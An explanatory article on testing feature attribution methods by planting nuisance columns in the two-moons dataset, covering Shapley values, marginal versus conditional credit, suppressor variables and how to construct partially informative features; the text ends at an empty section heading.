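# Testing whether feature attribution methods credit injected nuisance features

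## The test and the ideas it uses

Feature attribution methods assign a number to each input of a machine learning model for how much it contributed to the model's output. For example, a lender's model might use an applicant's income, rent history and forty other columns of a table to estimate the probability of default. An attribution method then gives each column a share of the credit or blame for that probability. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods over the past decade, and the methods often disagree. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. With ordinary data, it is hard to tell which explanation is more accurate because there is no independent record of what the model relied on.

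One way around the difficulty is to add an input whose relation to the right answer the experimenter already knows. Before training, the experimenter adds a column to the table, such as random numbers or a copy of the answer the model has to predict. The added column is called a nuisance feature, even when it is the most useful column in the table. An attribution method should give the random numbers almost no credit and the copy a great deal.

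### The two-moons experiment

Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, ran the simplest form of the test. All five authors worked at the company ZestFinance and wanted to explain the scores of loan underwriting models. They used the two-moons data, a toy problem from the Python library scikit-learn. The library's generator, documented in scikit-learn's *sklearn.datasets.make_moons*, places points along two interleaving half circles, or moons, with optional Gaussian noise, and labels each point 0 or 1 according to its moon. A classifier, which is a model that sorts inputs into classes, gets a point's two coordinates and has to predict this label, called the target.

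Merrill and colleagues randomly split 20,000 points into 14,000 for training and 6,000 for testing. They made three versions of a third column and trained a separate classifier on each version.

| Condition | Third column | Credit it should get, on their view |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | random noise | none |
| Partial | equal mixture of noise and the target | some |
| Full | the target itself | all |

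Each classifier was an XGBoost model, a kind of tree ensemble, with 25 trees of depth 6. All three reached a high AUC, which is the probability that a model scores a random member of class 1 above a random member of class 0. The high AUC in the noise condition means that the two coordinates alone are enough for a good classifier. They are still in the table when the third column is a copy of the target, so it is debatable whether the copy should get *all* the credit.

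The authors reported that their own method, Generalized Integrated Gradients, credited only the two coordinates in the noise condition, all three columns in the partial condition, and only the third column in the full condition, as they had expected. Their evidence is a set of plots with one panel per column, in which each dot shows a value of the column and the credit for that value.

This is thin evidence for the method. Merrill and colleagues give no numbers, so a reader cannot tell whether "none" means zero or 2%, and a third column could count as getting "some" credit with 5% of it or 95%. They also ran no second method on these data. They compared theirs with TreeExplainer, an established method for tree ensembles, but on a different toy problem, two overlapping ovals with no added column. TreeExplainer might therefore have passed the two-moons test as well. They describe one model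 per condition and one random split, and report no repeated runs, so the variation between runs is unknown. They had also applied for a patent on the technique they were demonstrating.

The mixture is the vaguest part of the set-up. A caption describes it as a blend of a Gaussian and the target but doesn't give the Gaussian's spread. Suppose the column is half the target plus half a Gaussian variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The two classes are then 0.5 apart on the column, each with a spread of 0.5σ, and the best single cut-off classifies a fraction Φ(1/(2σ)) of the points correctly, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That fraction is 69% with σ = 1 and 98% with σ = 0.25. With σ = 0.1, the column is practically a copy of the target. The right amount of credit for an "equal mixture" therefore depends on σ.

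Merrill and colleagues write that they normalised the points with scikit-learn's standard "normalize" call, which may have changed the data themselves. According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.preprocessing.normalize*, that function by default rescales each row, not each column, to length 1. If they ran it with its defaults on the two coordinates, it moved each point along its ray from the origin onto the unit circle. The moon shapes were then lost, and points from different moons that lay in the same direction landed on the same spot. The two coordinates would satisfy x² + y² = 1, so either one would determine the other up to its sign. They would also separate the classes less well than before, which would make them less useful alternatives to the third column in the partial condition. The wording may just be loose, since they also mention a "load_data" call for fetching the moons, whereas the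 function in scikit-learn is make_moons. Anyone who repeats the experiment should probably try both readings.

### Trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, each about one column, such as whether the first coordinate is below 0.4. Each answer sends a row left or right until it reaches a leaf, which holds a prediction. Training builds the tree from the top down. At each node, it searches the columns for the question, or split, that best separates the labels of the training rows that reach that node. The tree's depth is the number of questions on the longest route from the top to a leaf. A tree of depth 6 has at most 63 splits and 64 leaves.

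Single trees tend to overfit, meaning they pick up accidents of the training rows along with the real pattern. A random forest counters this by averaging many different trees. According to *Ensembles*, a chapter of scikit-learn's user guide, the trees differ for two reasons. Each tree trains on its own sample of rows, drawn with replacement, and each split can use only a random subset of the columns. The rows missing from a tree's sample are its out-of-bag rows, which can be used to check the tree on data it hasn't seen.

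For classification, the guide recommends a random subset whose size is the square root of the number of columns. With three columns the square root is about 1.7, which the software rounds down to one. A forest trained this way on the widened two-moons table would have only one column available at each split, so it would put about a third of its splits on the third column even if that column held only noise.

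Boosting, the technique behind XGBoost, builds trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. The model's score is the sum of the trees' outputs, usually with each scaled down by a factor called the learning rate. In two-class problems, an S-shaped function then turns the sum into a probability. Credit for the raw sum and credit for the probability are different quantities, which mattered to Merrill and colleagues because lenders act on transformed scores. Twenty-five trees of depth 6 can have up to 1,575 splits in total, so on a table with three columns, a few splits could easily use the noise column by chance.

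### Attribution and the Shapley value

A local attribution explains a single prediction, such as one applicant's score of 0.7. A global attribution covers a whole dataset, and analysts often compute it by combining many local ones. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) links local attribution to regulatory compliance and global attribution to choosing which columns to keep in a model. The two-moons plots are local, with a separate credit for every point and column. Averaging the absolute credit of the third column over the plotted points would have given a global number for each plot, in place of the word "some".

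"All the credit" implies a fixed total. In the additive methods that Sarpong and Commey survey, that total is the gap between the model's output for the row being explained and its output for some reference, such as an average row or a row of zeros. The credits of all the columns sum to this gap, but the methods divide it differently.

The most studied way of dividing it comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how players who earn a payoff together might split it. In attribution the players are the columns and the payoff is the model's output. Imagine that someone reveals the columns of a row one at a time, in random order, and notes how much the output changes when column *i* arrives. The average change over all possible orders is the Shapley value of column *i*:

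$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *d* columns, and *S* ranges over every set of columns that excludes *i*. The value function *v*(*S*) represents the model's output when one knows only the columns in *S*. The fraction is the probability that a random ordering of the columns places exactly the members of *S* before *i*.

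Sarpong and Commey work through a small case in which the model multiplies two features, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, and the row is (1, 1), so the output is 1. If unknown features count as 0, *v* is 1 when both features are known and 0 otherwise. Whichever feature is revealed first therefore adds 0, and the other adds 1. Averaged over the two possible orders, each feature gets ½, and the two halves sum to the output. If an unknown x₁ instead counts as 1, while an unknown x₂ still counts as 0, revealing x₁ changes nothing in either order, and x₂ gets all the credit. The model and the row are the same in both cases, and each answer is correct for the reference it uses.

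If we add a third column to this example and the model still computes x₁x₂, there are six possible orders. The third column adds 0 in every order, so its Shapley value is 0, and the other two still get half each. In general, a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing. Game theorists call this the dummy or null-player rule. Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies this rule and three other conditions: the credits sum to the total, interchangeable players get equal credit, and each player's credit in a sum of two games is the sum of their credits in each game.

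The expectation of "none" in the noise condition is loosely based on the null-player rule, which applies to columns the model ignores. A model can still split on a noise column, even though the column is unrelated to the target.

The value function is also loosely specified. A trained classifier normally has no output for a row with missing columns, so whoever computes Shapley values has to supply one. Merrill and colleagues call this step a "lift" and object that it is arbitrary. One of their examples sets *v*(*S*) to zero for every set except the full one, which gives each of the *d* columns a credit of f(x)/*d*. On the widened two-moons table, the third column would get a third of the credit, even in a model that never splits on it. This doesn't break the null-player rule, because under this value function the output changes when the third column is added last. Nobody uses such a value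 function in practice, but the example shows that the rule's guarantee of zero credit applies to *v*, and carries over to the model only if *v* is a sensible stand-in for it. The value functions in common use fill in the unknown columns from other rows of data. Some ignore how those columns depend on the known ones and others take it into account. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree only when the columns are independent.

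The other obstacle is the amount of computation. The formula needs *v* for every subset of columns, which means 8 subsets for three columns and about a million for twenty. SHAP, the family of methods that brought Shapley values into everyday machine learning, consists largely of ways to avoid going through every subset. Its version for tree ensembles, TreeSHAP, uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values quickly. Merrill and colleagues used TreeExplainer, which runs TreeSHAP, for comparison.

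Permutation importance and mean decrease in impurity (MDI), both global scores, are also common in tests of this kind. Permutation importance measures how far the model's accuracy, or another performance score, falls when one column is shuffled so that its values no longer line up with the target. The example in scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* adds two random columns, one categorical and one numerical, to data on Titanic passengers, which is effectively the noise condition. MDI applies to tree ensembles and adds up how much the splits on a column reduce the impurity of the training labels. According to scikit-learn, MDI favours columns with many distinct values, such as a column of random decimals.

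Integrated gradients is a local score for smooth models such as neural networks. It follows the straight line from a reference input to the actual input and adds up how much of the change in output comes from each feature. The output of a tree ensemble is flat with sudden jumps, so its gradient is either zero or undefined. Generalized Integrated Gradients, the method in the two-moons experiment, handles these jumps by crediting each one to the columns whose thresholds the line crosses at that point. It always explains the difference in output between two inputs, but Merrill and colleagues do not say which inputs they compared the moon points with.

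### What people use attributions for

The test matters in practice because people use attributions to find out whether a model relies on something it should not. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, studied a language model that reads the notes from the day of a patient's spine surgery and predicts whether the patient will go home the next day. Their data covered 1,956 surgical stays, 438 of which ended in a next-day discharge. They had filtered the notes by timestamp to keep out information from after the decision, but SHAP still ranked words such as "discharge" and "dc" among the biggest contributors to a positive prediction. Such words can largely reveal the outcome, as when a note says that the patient will likely go home tomorrow.

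The researchers then masked the words that had high SHAP values and appeared on a prepared list of discharge terms, and retrained the model. The new version made more cautious predictions, and its probabilities were better calibrated, meaning closer to the observed frequencies. It did not consistently rank patients better, and it caught fewer next-day discharges. Cho and colleagues regard this as a tradeoff of removing a shortcut, and they concede that some of the masked words may have reflected legitimate clinical planning. An attribution can at best show that a model relies on a word, so a clinician has to judge whether it should.

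Cho and colleagues used SHAP values to help decide which words to remove from the training data, but they had no separate measure of how heavily the first model relied on "dc". If SHAP had given the word too little credit, it would have stayed in the data. The prepared list kept harmless words from being deleted, but it couldn't catch a giveaway that nobody had listed. Planting a column partly solves this problem, because the experimenter knows in advance which column holds the giveaway.

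Medical imaging has the same problem, with pixels in place of words. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists surgical skin markings in photographs of skin lesions, and chest drains and left-right markers in X-rays, as features that have misled classifiers. A person can see a chest drain, but earlier work by the same authors found that classifiers for Alzheimer's disease used the patient's sex and race from brain scans even where no human could make out the cue. In such a case, an auditor cannot check an attribution map by eye and has to trust the method that produced it.

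In lending, attribution credits may become the reasons given to a customer. Merrill and colleagues had in mind US loan underwriting, where a lender must be able to explain each decision based on a model. According to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), the Federal Reserve has cautioned that a borrower's rent and job history can stand in for unfair criteria when lenders use it in their decisions. If an attribution method credits a column the model never used, a rejected applicant gets a false reason. If it spreads a proxy's credit thinly over a dozen harmless columns, the proxy may go unnoticed.

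## Deciding what the correct credit would be

Merrill and colleagues expected the third column's credit to go from none to some to all, but they did not say what the credit was supposed to measure. It could measure the column's association with the target, how much the fitted model uses the column, or how much the column contributes to the model's accuracy. These three tend to rise and fall together in ordinary data, but they can differ for an added column, so a result that is wrong under one meaning can be correct under another.

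### Association, use and accuracy

A column is associated with the target if knowing its value changes the probabilities of the target's values. This depends only on the data, so a column's association is the same whether someone trains XGBoost or a random forest on the table.

Whether a model uses a column depends only on the fitted model. The model uses the column if changing that input, with the other inputs held fixed, changes the output for at least some rows, whether the prediction gets better or worse.

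A column contributes to accuracy if the model predicts new rows worse without it. "Without it" can mean shuffling the column and keeping the model, or deleting the column and retraining. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes an R package for computing feature importance scores, states that these scores measure reliance under the chosen scheme, not statistical dependence in general. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) similarly distinguishes a column that helps predict the target by itself from one that still helps when the other columns are known. Neither property implies the other, and according to the guide, no single importance score can reveal both.

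In the simulations Loecher (2023) reports in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, noise columns with many distinct values received a good deal of SHAP credit. He calls this a bias and proposes a correction, but he grants in his conclusion that it is a bias only for someone studying relationships in the data. For someone studying the trees it "actually represents a true effect", because the trees do split on those columns more often and closer to the top. He adds that when a model misrepresents the data, any importance measure must be biased about one or the other. This is hard to dispute, because if the model depends on a column and the target doesn't, the correct credit is above zero for the model and zero for the data, and a single score can't match both.

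Campbell, Roder and colleagues (2021), in *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles*, think that an explanation of an individual prediction, such as a cancer patient's risk, should include an uninformative column if the model relied on it for that patient. They also define use more strictly than most. Suppose a tree splits first on x₁, then on x₂ in the left branch and on x₃ in the right. Its four leaves output −1 or +1, and a quarter of the training rows end up in each. One row goes left and gets −1, but its x₃ value would have led to +1 on the right. The tree never checks x₃ for this row, yet the row's marginal Shapley value for x₃ is +0.25, because in half of the orders x₃ is added before x₁, while the calculation is still averaging over both branches. Campbell and colleagues argue that the credit should be zero. "Use by the model" can therefore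 mean use somewhere in the model or use for the row in question.

A model can also rely heavily on an input that makes its predictions on test data less accurate. Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, trained XGBoost to predict whether a student would answer a question correctly. One input was the difficulty of the skill involved. In an early version, they computed it for each training row as the share of correct answers among all the *other* rows for that skill. If seven of a skill's ten answers are correct, the input is 6/9 for a correct row and 7/9 for an incorrect one, so it reveals the answer. The trees memorised this pattern. Skill difficulty rose to 36% of the total SHAP credit, while the AUC on test data fell from about 0.77 to about 0.63.

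The 36% may have correctly described what the model was doing, but it had the wrong sign as a measure of contribution to accuracy on new students. Padi and colleagues noticed the bug when they removed the top-ranked columns, retrained the model and did not find the loss of accuracy they were looking for. From the SHAP values alone, skill difficulty would have looked like an excellent predictor.

### Two columns that both give the answer away

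The full condition is simple enough to work through by hand. Let z be the added copy of the target, and let a single column x stand in for the original coordinates. The target is 1 for half of the rows and 0 for the rest, and x and z both equal it on every row. Suppose the trained model outputs z and ignores x. For a positive row, where x = z = 1, the output is 1. The average output is 0.5, so the credit to divide between x and z is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

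The correct credit depends on the value function. The marginal version fills in an unknown column using values from the whole dataset, while the conditional version uses only rows that match the known columns.

| Known columns | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x only | 0.5 | 1 |
| z only | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The marginal and conditional versions differ only when x alone is known. The marginal version then draws z at random, so the model outputs 1 in half of the draws. The conditional version uses only rows with x = 1, where z is also 1. Under the marginal version, z adds 0.5 whether it becomes known first or second, and x adds nothing, so z gets the whole 0.5. Under the conditional version, whichever column becomes known first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25.

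Now suppose training had produced a model that outputs x instead. It would make the same prediction on every row, so accuracy on such rows could not distinguish the two models. The marginal answer reverses to 0.5 for x and 0 for z, while the conditional answer stays at 0.25 each. For a model that outputs the average of x and z, both answers would be 0.25 each.

By saying "all", Merrill and colleagues are therefore predicting which of several equally good models the training algorithm will find. That prediction is reasonable for boosted trees, because training should choose the copy first. A single split on the copy separates the classes perfectly, whereas the two moons features need many splits.

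Defining the correct credit as the loss in accuracy gives two more answers, depending on how the loss is measured. Shuffling z in the model that outputs z cuts its accuracy from 100% to about 50%. Deleting z and retraining does not reduce accuracy, because the new model can use x.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, work through almost the same example and conclude that the conditional version is wrong, since it credits a column that the model ignores. They argue that a program's inputs cause its output, so the way to find out what an input does is to set it to a value and let the others vary as they usually do. This gives the marginal value function. They distinguish an applicant's actual income from the number fed into the model and are concerned only with the number, so how the columns influence one another in the world doesn't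 matter. The original SHAP paper of 2017 had defined its values conditionally and used the marginal version as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the definition was wrong and the approximation right, and they warn against attempts to "improve" the approximation.

The drawback of the marginal version is that it evaluates the model on rows that cannot occur, such as x = 1 with z = 0. In the worked example, the model that outputs x and the model that outputs z differ only on such rows, so the credit each feature gets depends entirely on them. Whether that is a fault depends on how the data might change. If a sensor could fail or an applicant could falsify one column, the two models could give different outputs, and someone should know which one is in use. If the columns will always agree, it is odd to give opposite explanations for two models that always behave the same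 way.

### Truth to the model and truth to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) named the two sides of this disagreement. They called marginal credit "true to the model" and conditional credit "true to the data", terms that later papers use, and argued that the choice between them depends on the application.

In one example, Chen and colleagues used health survey data on 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index (BMI). Marginal Shapley values give BMI no credit. Conditional values give it some because it correlates with columns that the model does use. This credit misdescribes the model's formula, but it could help someone check whether a lender's model relies on proxies for an attribute the lender left out. They concede that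 simpler tools, such as a table of correlations, can also find such proxies.

They also ran one experiment in favour of each side. In the one for truth to the model, they trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans to predict default. They ranked each applicant's columns by credit and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal credit of a column is its weight times its value's distance from the average, which is exactly how far the log-odds move when the average replaces the value.

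The experiment on truth to the data was a fairer comparison. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response by summing the activity of 40 genes and adding noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one column from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional credit ranked more of the 40 genes near the top than marginal credit did, because it gave some credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. But marginal credit worked about as well once they switched to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated columns. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating conditional credit took six hours. A biologist who cares more about the genes than any one model may do better to change the model than the attribution method.

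### A column that is useless alone and indispensable in company

In the full condition, both columns are informative, and the dispute is over how to share credit between them. A suppressor is harder to credit because it is independent of the target, yet the best model still needs it.

Let y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let s be Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2, drawn independently of y. The table has two columns, x₁ = y + s and x₂ = s. A classifier that sees only x₂ is right half of the time. One that sees only x₁ can predict y from the sign of x₁ and be right 69% of the time. One that sees both can recover y exactly by computing x₁ − x₂.

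Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues raised this problem for brain imaging in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). Researchers in that field often read a linear model's weights as a map of the regions involved in a task. One of the paper's examples is a surgeon who needs to know where a function originates to decide which brain tissue to remove, and who could be badly misled by such a map. In the two-column example, the weights are 1 and −1, so reading them the same way makes the columns look equally important.

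*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of a blood marker for it differs between the sexes. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. An attribution method then credits sex, and a clinician may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease.

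The scores for one row, with y = 1 and s = 2, show how much the meanings differ. These values give x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, and the model outputs 1, compared with an average output of 0. The Shapley values below are for this row, and the other scores are for the whole dataset.

| Score | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance with the target | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal Shapley value | 3 | −2 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 0.82 | 0.18 |
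| Accuracy lost by shuffling the column | 50 points | 36 points |
| Accuracy lost by deleting it and retraining | 50 points | 31 points |

The marginal values are each column's weight times its distance from the average. For the conditional values, the expected output given only x₁ = 3 is about 0.64, and learning x₂ raises it to 1. Knowing only x₂ leaves the expected output at 0. The suppressor, x₂, therefore adds 0.36 when it comes second and nothing when it comes first, which averages 0.18. Both methods credit x₂, but its marginal value is negative and its conditional value is positive. Under the marginal values, x₂ receives 40% of the absolute credit.

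*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a more general case, in which the two columns share only part of their noise. Both kinds of SHAP value, permutation importance, integrated gradients and LIME (a method that fits a simple model around one prediction) credit the suppressor whenever the noise correlates. Looking only at the top-ranked columns doesn't help, because the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative column. A few methods give the suppressor exactly zero credit. One is Pattern, which scores a column by its covariance with the model's output. In the example above, the output is y, and x₂ has no covariance with y.

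A noise column has to be independent of the other columns as well as of the target, or it can act as a suppressor. For example, the two-moons generator can add Gaussian noise to the coordinates. An experimenter who reused that noise as the third column would accidentally create a suppressor, and a good model would rely on it heavily to correct the noisy coordinates.

### Should a suppressor get credit?

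Wilming and colleagues (2021) proposed that a method should credit a column as important only if the column is associated with the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) calls this the statistical association property. A column that is associated with the target may still get no credit, for instance because the model ignores it.

Their main reason is that people already read attributions this way. A doctor takes a highlighted symptom to be a sign of the disease, and may reject a good model because an irrelevant column is highlighted. In hiring, a model that puts weight on sex may be exploiting it, or may be removing the influence of sex from another column. A regulator should respond to these two cases in opposite ways, but the credit looks the same in both.

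They also question whether the model "uses" x₂ at all. If the noise s rises by 1, both columns rise by 1 and the output x₁ − x₂ stays the same. The output is statistically independent of x₂. Changing x₂ affects the output only if x₁ is held fixed, which is the kind of change Janzing and colleagues have in mind. The two camps can therefore agree on every fact about this model and still assign credit differently, because one considers changes in the noise itself and the other considers changes in a single input.

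The opposing view is more common in work on attribution. Sarpong and Commey define faithfulness as whether an attribution reflects what the model does. A common way to measure it is to remove the top-ranked inputs and see how much the prediction changes. By that standard, a score of zero for x₂ is a serious mistake. An engineer who trusted it might delete the column, and the retrained model's accuracy would be 69% instead of 100%.

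Wilming and colleagues accepted in 2021 that knowing what influences a model can be useful for debugging, but replied that one cannot understand a model without knowing the distribution of its training data, since x₁ and x₂ move together and changing one alone produces unrealistic rows. Haufe and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper that deleting a suppressor always hurts performance, so removal tests give higher scores to methods that credit suppressors, which they regard as a flaw in the tests. The loss of accuracy is real, so this argument will persuade only readers who already think that x₂ deserves no credit. Their case is stronger as a warning about how people misread attributions than as a proof that the attributions are wrong.

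Wilming and colleagues' 2021 benchmark has the same weakness as the loan experiment. They made images of 8 by 8 pixels in which some pixels were associated with the class and others only shared noise, and they scored each method on how well it separated the two kinds. Pattern scored close to perfect, while LIME and permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. In linear data like these, the associated pixels are exactly those that covary with the target, so Pattern, which is based on covariance, was bound to do well. The results do show that the popular methods fail to find associated pixels, which matters to anyone who uses them for that purpose. The researchers say it is hard to estimate how often suppressors distort explanations in real data.

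The association rule can also deny credit to features that determine the target. For example, if two fair coins are each scored as +1 or −1 and the target is their product, neither coin alone helps predict the target, but together they determine it. The rule credits neither coin, even when a model uses both to predict the target perfectly. Martin and Haufe (2026) use this example in *cc-Shapley* to argue against scoring columns one at a time. They write the coins as 0 and 1, but the example works only with −1 and +1. Their argument is a notable concession because Haufe also co-authored the papers that proposed the rule.

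Martin and Haufe's remedy is a Shapley value that uses knowledge of causes. They illustrate it with a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test, so that carbohydrates and diabetes both raise the glucose reading. For a given reading, a bigger breakfast makes diabetes less likely, because the food explains the high glucose. Ordinary Shapley values based on the data therefore count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes. Martin and Haufe instead calculate what would follow if someone *set* the glucose level. A level set from outside carries no information about diabetes or breakfast, so breakfast gets zero credit, as a suppressor should on their view. The two coins keep their credit, because nothing causes either coin, so setting one is the same as observing it.

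The method needs a causal diagram. Someone who adds a column to a real table knows how that column was generated, but seldom knows this about the other columns. The resulting credit also concerns the target rather than a particular model's formula, so it wouldn't stop the engineer from deleting x₂.

More recent work hasn't settled the matter. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) counts credit for a suppressor as a false positive, and Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, also start from the association rule in their study of watermarked images. But the two sides are closer than they seem. Haufe and colleagues accept that a regulator, a physician and a developer need different explanations and that no single one can serve all three, which is close to what Chen and colleagues concluded about loans and genes. Anyone running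 the nuisance-feature test therefore has to say in advance which kind of credit a method is supposed to report.

### Predictions for the three conditions

The predictions below are for the two-moons test. They assume that the noise column is independent of everything else in the dataset, and that a classifier using only the two coordinates can be good but not perfect. Accuracy has two rows because shuffling and retraining give different results.

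No row guarantees the "none, some, all" pattern that Merrill and colleagues expected. If credit is based on association, the copy cannot receive all of it, because the coordinates are still associated with the target when the copy is present. Credit based on use can match the pattern, but only if the trees never split on the noise and, in the full condition, rely only on the copy.

| Credit follows | Noise | Partial | Full |
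|---|---|---|---|
| Association with the target | none | some, and more as the column's own noise shrinks | the maximum, though the coordinates keep theirs |
| Use by the fitted model | none if the trees never split on it, otherwise some | depends on which splits the trees chose | all if the model relies only on the copy, less if it also uses the coordinates |
| Accuracy on new rows, after shuffling | zero on average | depends on how heavily the model relies on it | large if the model relies only on the copy |
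| Accuracy on new rows, after retraining | zero, or negative if the noise caused overfitting | small, since the coordinates do most of the work | small, equal to the errors that the coordinates leave |

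## Building the data and confirming that the classifier uses the feature

Most of these predictions depend on how much the added column reveals about the target and on whether the trained model uses it. An experimenter has to establish both before computing attributions. The only check Merrill and colleagues report on their models is a high AUC, which a model can reach using the two coordinates alone.

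### The construction, step by step

A repeatable version of the two-moons test might go like this:

1. Generate 20,000 points, half from each moon, and record the coordinate noise and the random seed. Train a classifier on the two coordinates alone and note its accuracy on held-out rows.
2. Choose a form for the third column, such as binary or continuous, and keep it the same in all three conditions.
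3. Decide how informative the column should be in the partial condition. Generate each row's value from that row's label and fresh random numbers, and from nothing else.
4. Measure how informative the generated column actually is, to catch coding mistakes.
5. Split the rows into training and held-out sets, with the same split for all three conditions.
6. Train the classifiers and check which of them use the column.
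7. Repeat everything with new seeds.

Anyone who rescales the rows with scikit-learn's "normalize" function should do it before adding the column. If a point on the unit circle is given a third coordinate z and then normalised, its first two coordinates satisfy x² + y² = 1/(1 + z²). A model could then compute the size of z from those two coordinates without using the third column. Merrill and colleagues describe normalising before adding the column, which avoids this leak.

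The two moons are a convenient base task because they are easy to plot, but they have only two original columns. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, offer a compromise between toy and real data. They took a table of wines with 11 measurements each, generated artificial measurements with the same correlations, and labelled the artificial wines with a model fitted to the real ones. An experimenter who adds a column to such a table also knows how every other column was generated.

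Repetition matters because the result of a single run depends on chance as well as on the attribution method. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which tests a new attribution method on tabular data, generates a new dataset and trains a new model for each of four seeds. Clark and colleagues trained 25 models per condition for their watermark study, using five random splits and five random initialisations. Changing only the model's seed would leave out the variation that comes from the data. A model with 25 shallow trees trains quickly, so there is little reason to stop at four runs.

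### What "half noise, half target" can mean

The information in an "equal mixture" of noise and the target depends on how the experimenter codes the labels as well as on the spread of the noise. Suppose the column is the average of the label and standard normal noise. With labels 0 and 1, the class means are 0.5 apart, and each class has a standard deviation of 0.5. With labels −1 and 1, the means are 1 apart and the standard deviation is the same. If *d* is the distance between the means divided by the standard deviation, the column alone has an AUC of Φ(*d*/√2) and a best possible accuracy of Φ(*d*/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Recoding the labels doubles *d* from 1 to 2 and raises the AUC from 0.76 to 0.92.

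Statisticians also use "mixture" to mean drawing each value at random from one of two sources. Under that definition, a random half of the rows would hold the label itself and the other half would hold noise. The table compares these versions with two simpler columns, assuming the classes are equally common.

| Third column | AUC of the column alone | Best accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
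| average of normal noise and a 0/1 label | 0.76 | 69% | 0.16 bit |
| average of normal noise and a −1/1 label | 0.92 | 84% | 0.49 bit |
| 0/1 label in a random half of the rows, normal noise in the rest | 0.71 | 75% | 0.50 bit |
| binary column that equals the label with probability 0.75 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.19 bit |
| uniform noise between 0 and 1, plus 0.5 if the label is 1 | 0.88 | 75% | 0.50 bit |

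A single column's AUC is the AUC a model would get if it used the column's values as its scores, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for noise and 1 for a copy of the target. Stretching or shifting the column doesn't change its AUC. This suits tree ensembles, because their splits also depend only on the order of the values. But the AUC misses any relation that is not a steady rise or fall. If a column is near zero for one class and far from zero in either direction for the other, its AUC can be 0.5, although a tree could separate the classes with two splits. The column in the third row of the table has a milder form of this problem. Half of its entries are the exact label, but 0 and 1 lie in the middle of the noise values, so its AUC is only 0.71.

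Mutual information covers such cases. It measures how much uncertainty about the label disappears, on average, once the column's value is known:

$$I(Z;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z), \qquad H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

Here *Y* is the label, *Z* is the column, and *H* is the entropy, or uncertainty, in bits. A label with two equally common values has an entropy of 1 bit, so a perfect copy carries 1 bit and pure noise carries none. If a binary column matches the label with probability *q* = 0.75, the remaining uncertainty is −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 = 0.81 bit, so the column carries 0.19 bit. Its accuracy is halfway between guessing and certainty, but it carries less than a fifth of the information in a perfect copy. A binary column needs *q* = 0.89 to carry half a bit.

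It is probably best to report both numbers, since anyone who knows how the column was generated can calculate them. You can also choose an AUC first and calculate the noise level that produces it. If the column is a 0/1 label plus normal noise with standard deviation σ, then σ = 1/(√2 Φ⁻¹(AUC)), which gives 1.05 for an AUC of 0.75 and 0.55 for an AUC of 0.9. The measured AUC will differ slightly from the chosen one. For example, on 6,000 held-out rows, a pure noise column usually has an AUC within 0.015 of 0.5.

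The last row of the table belongs to a family of columns that fits all three conditions. Each column is uniform noise between 0 and 1, with δ added when the label is 1. Values below δ occur only in class 0, values above 1 occur only in class 1, and values in between are equally common in both. The column therefore determines the label for a fraction δ of the rows and gives no information about the label for the rest, so it carries exactly δ bits. Setting δ to 0, 0.5 and 1 gives a noise, a partial and a full condition, and the partial column carries exactly half as much information as the full one.

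### Other choices that change the outcome

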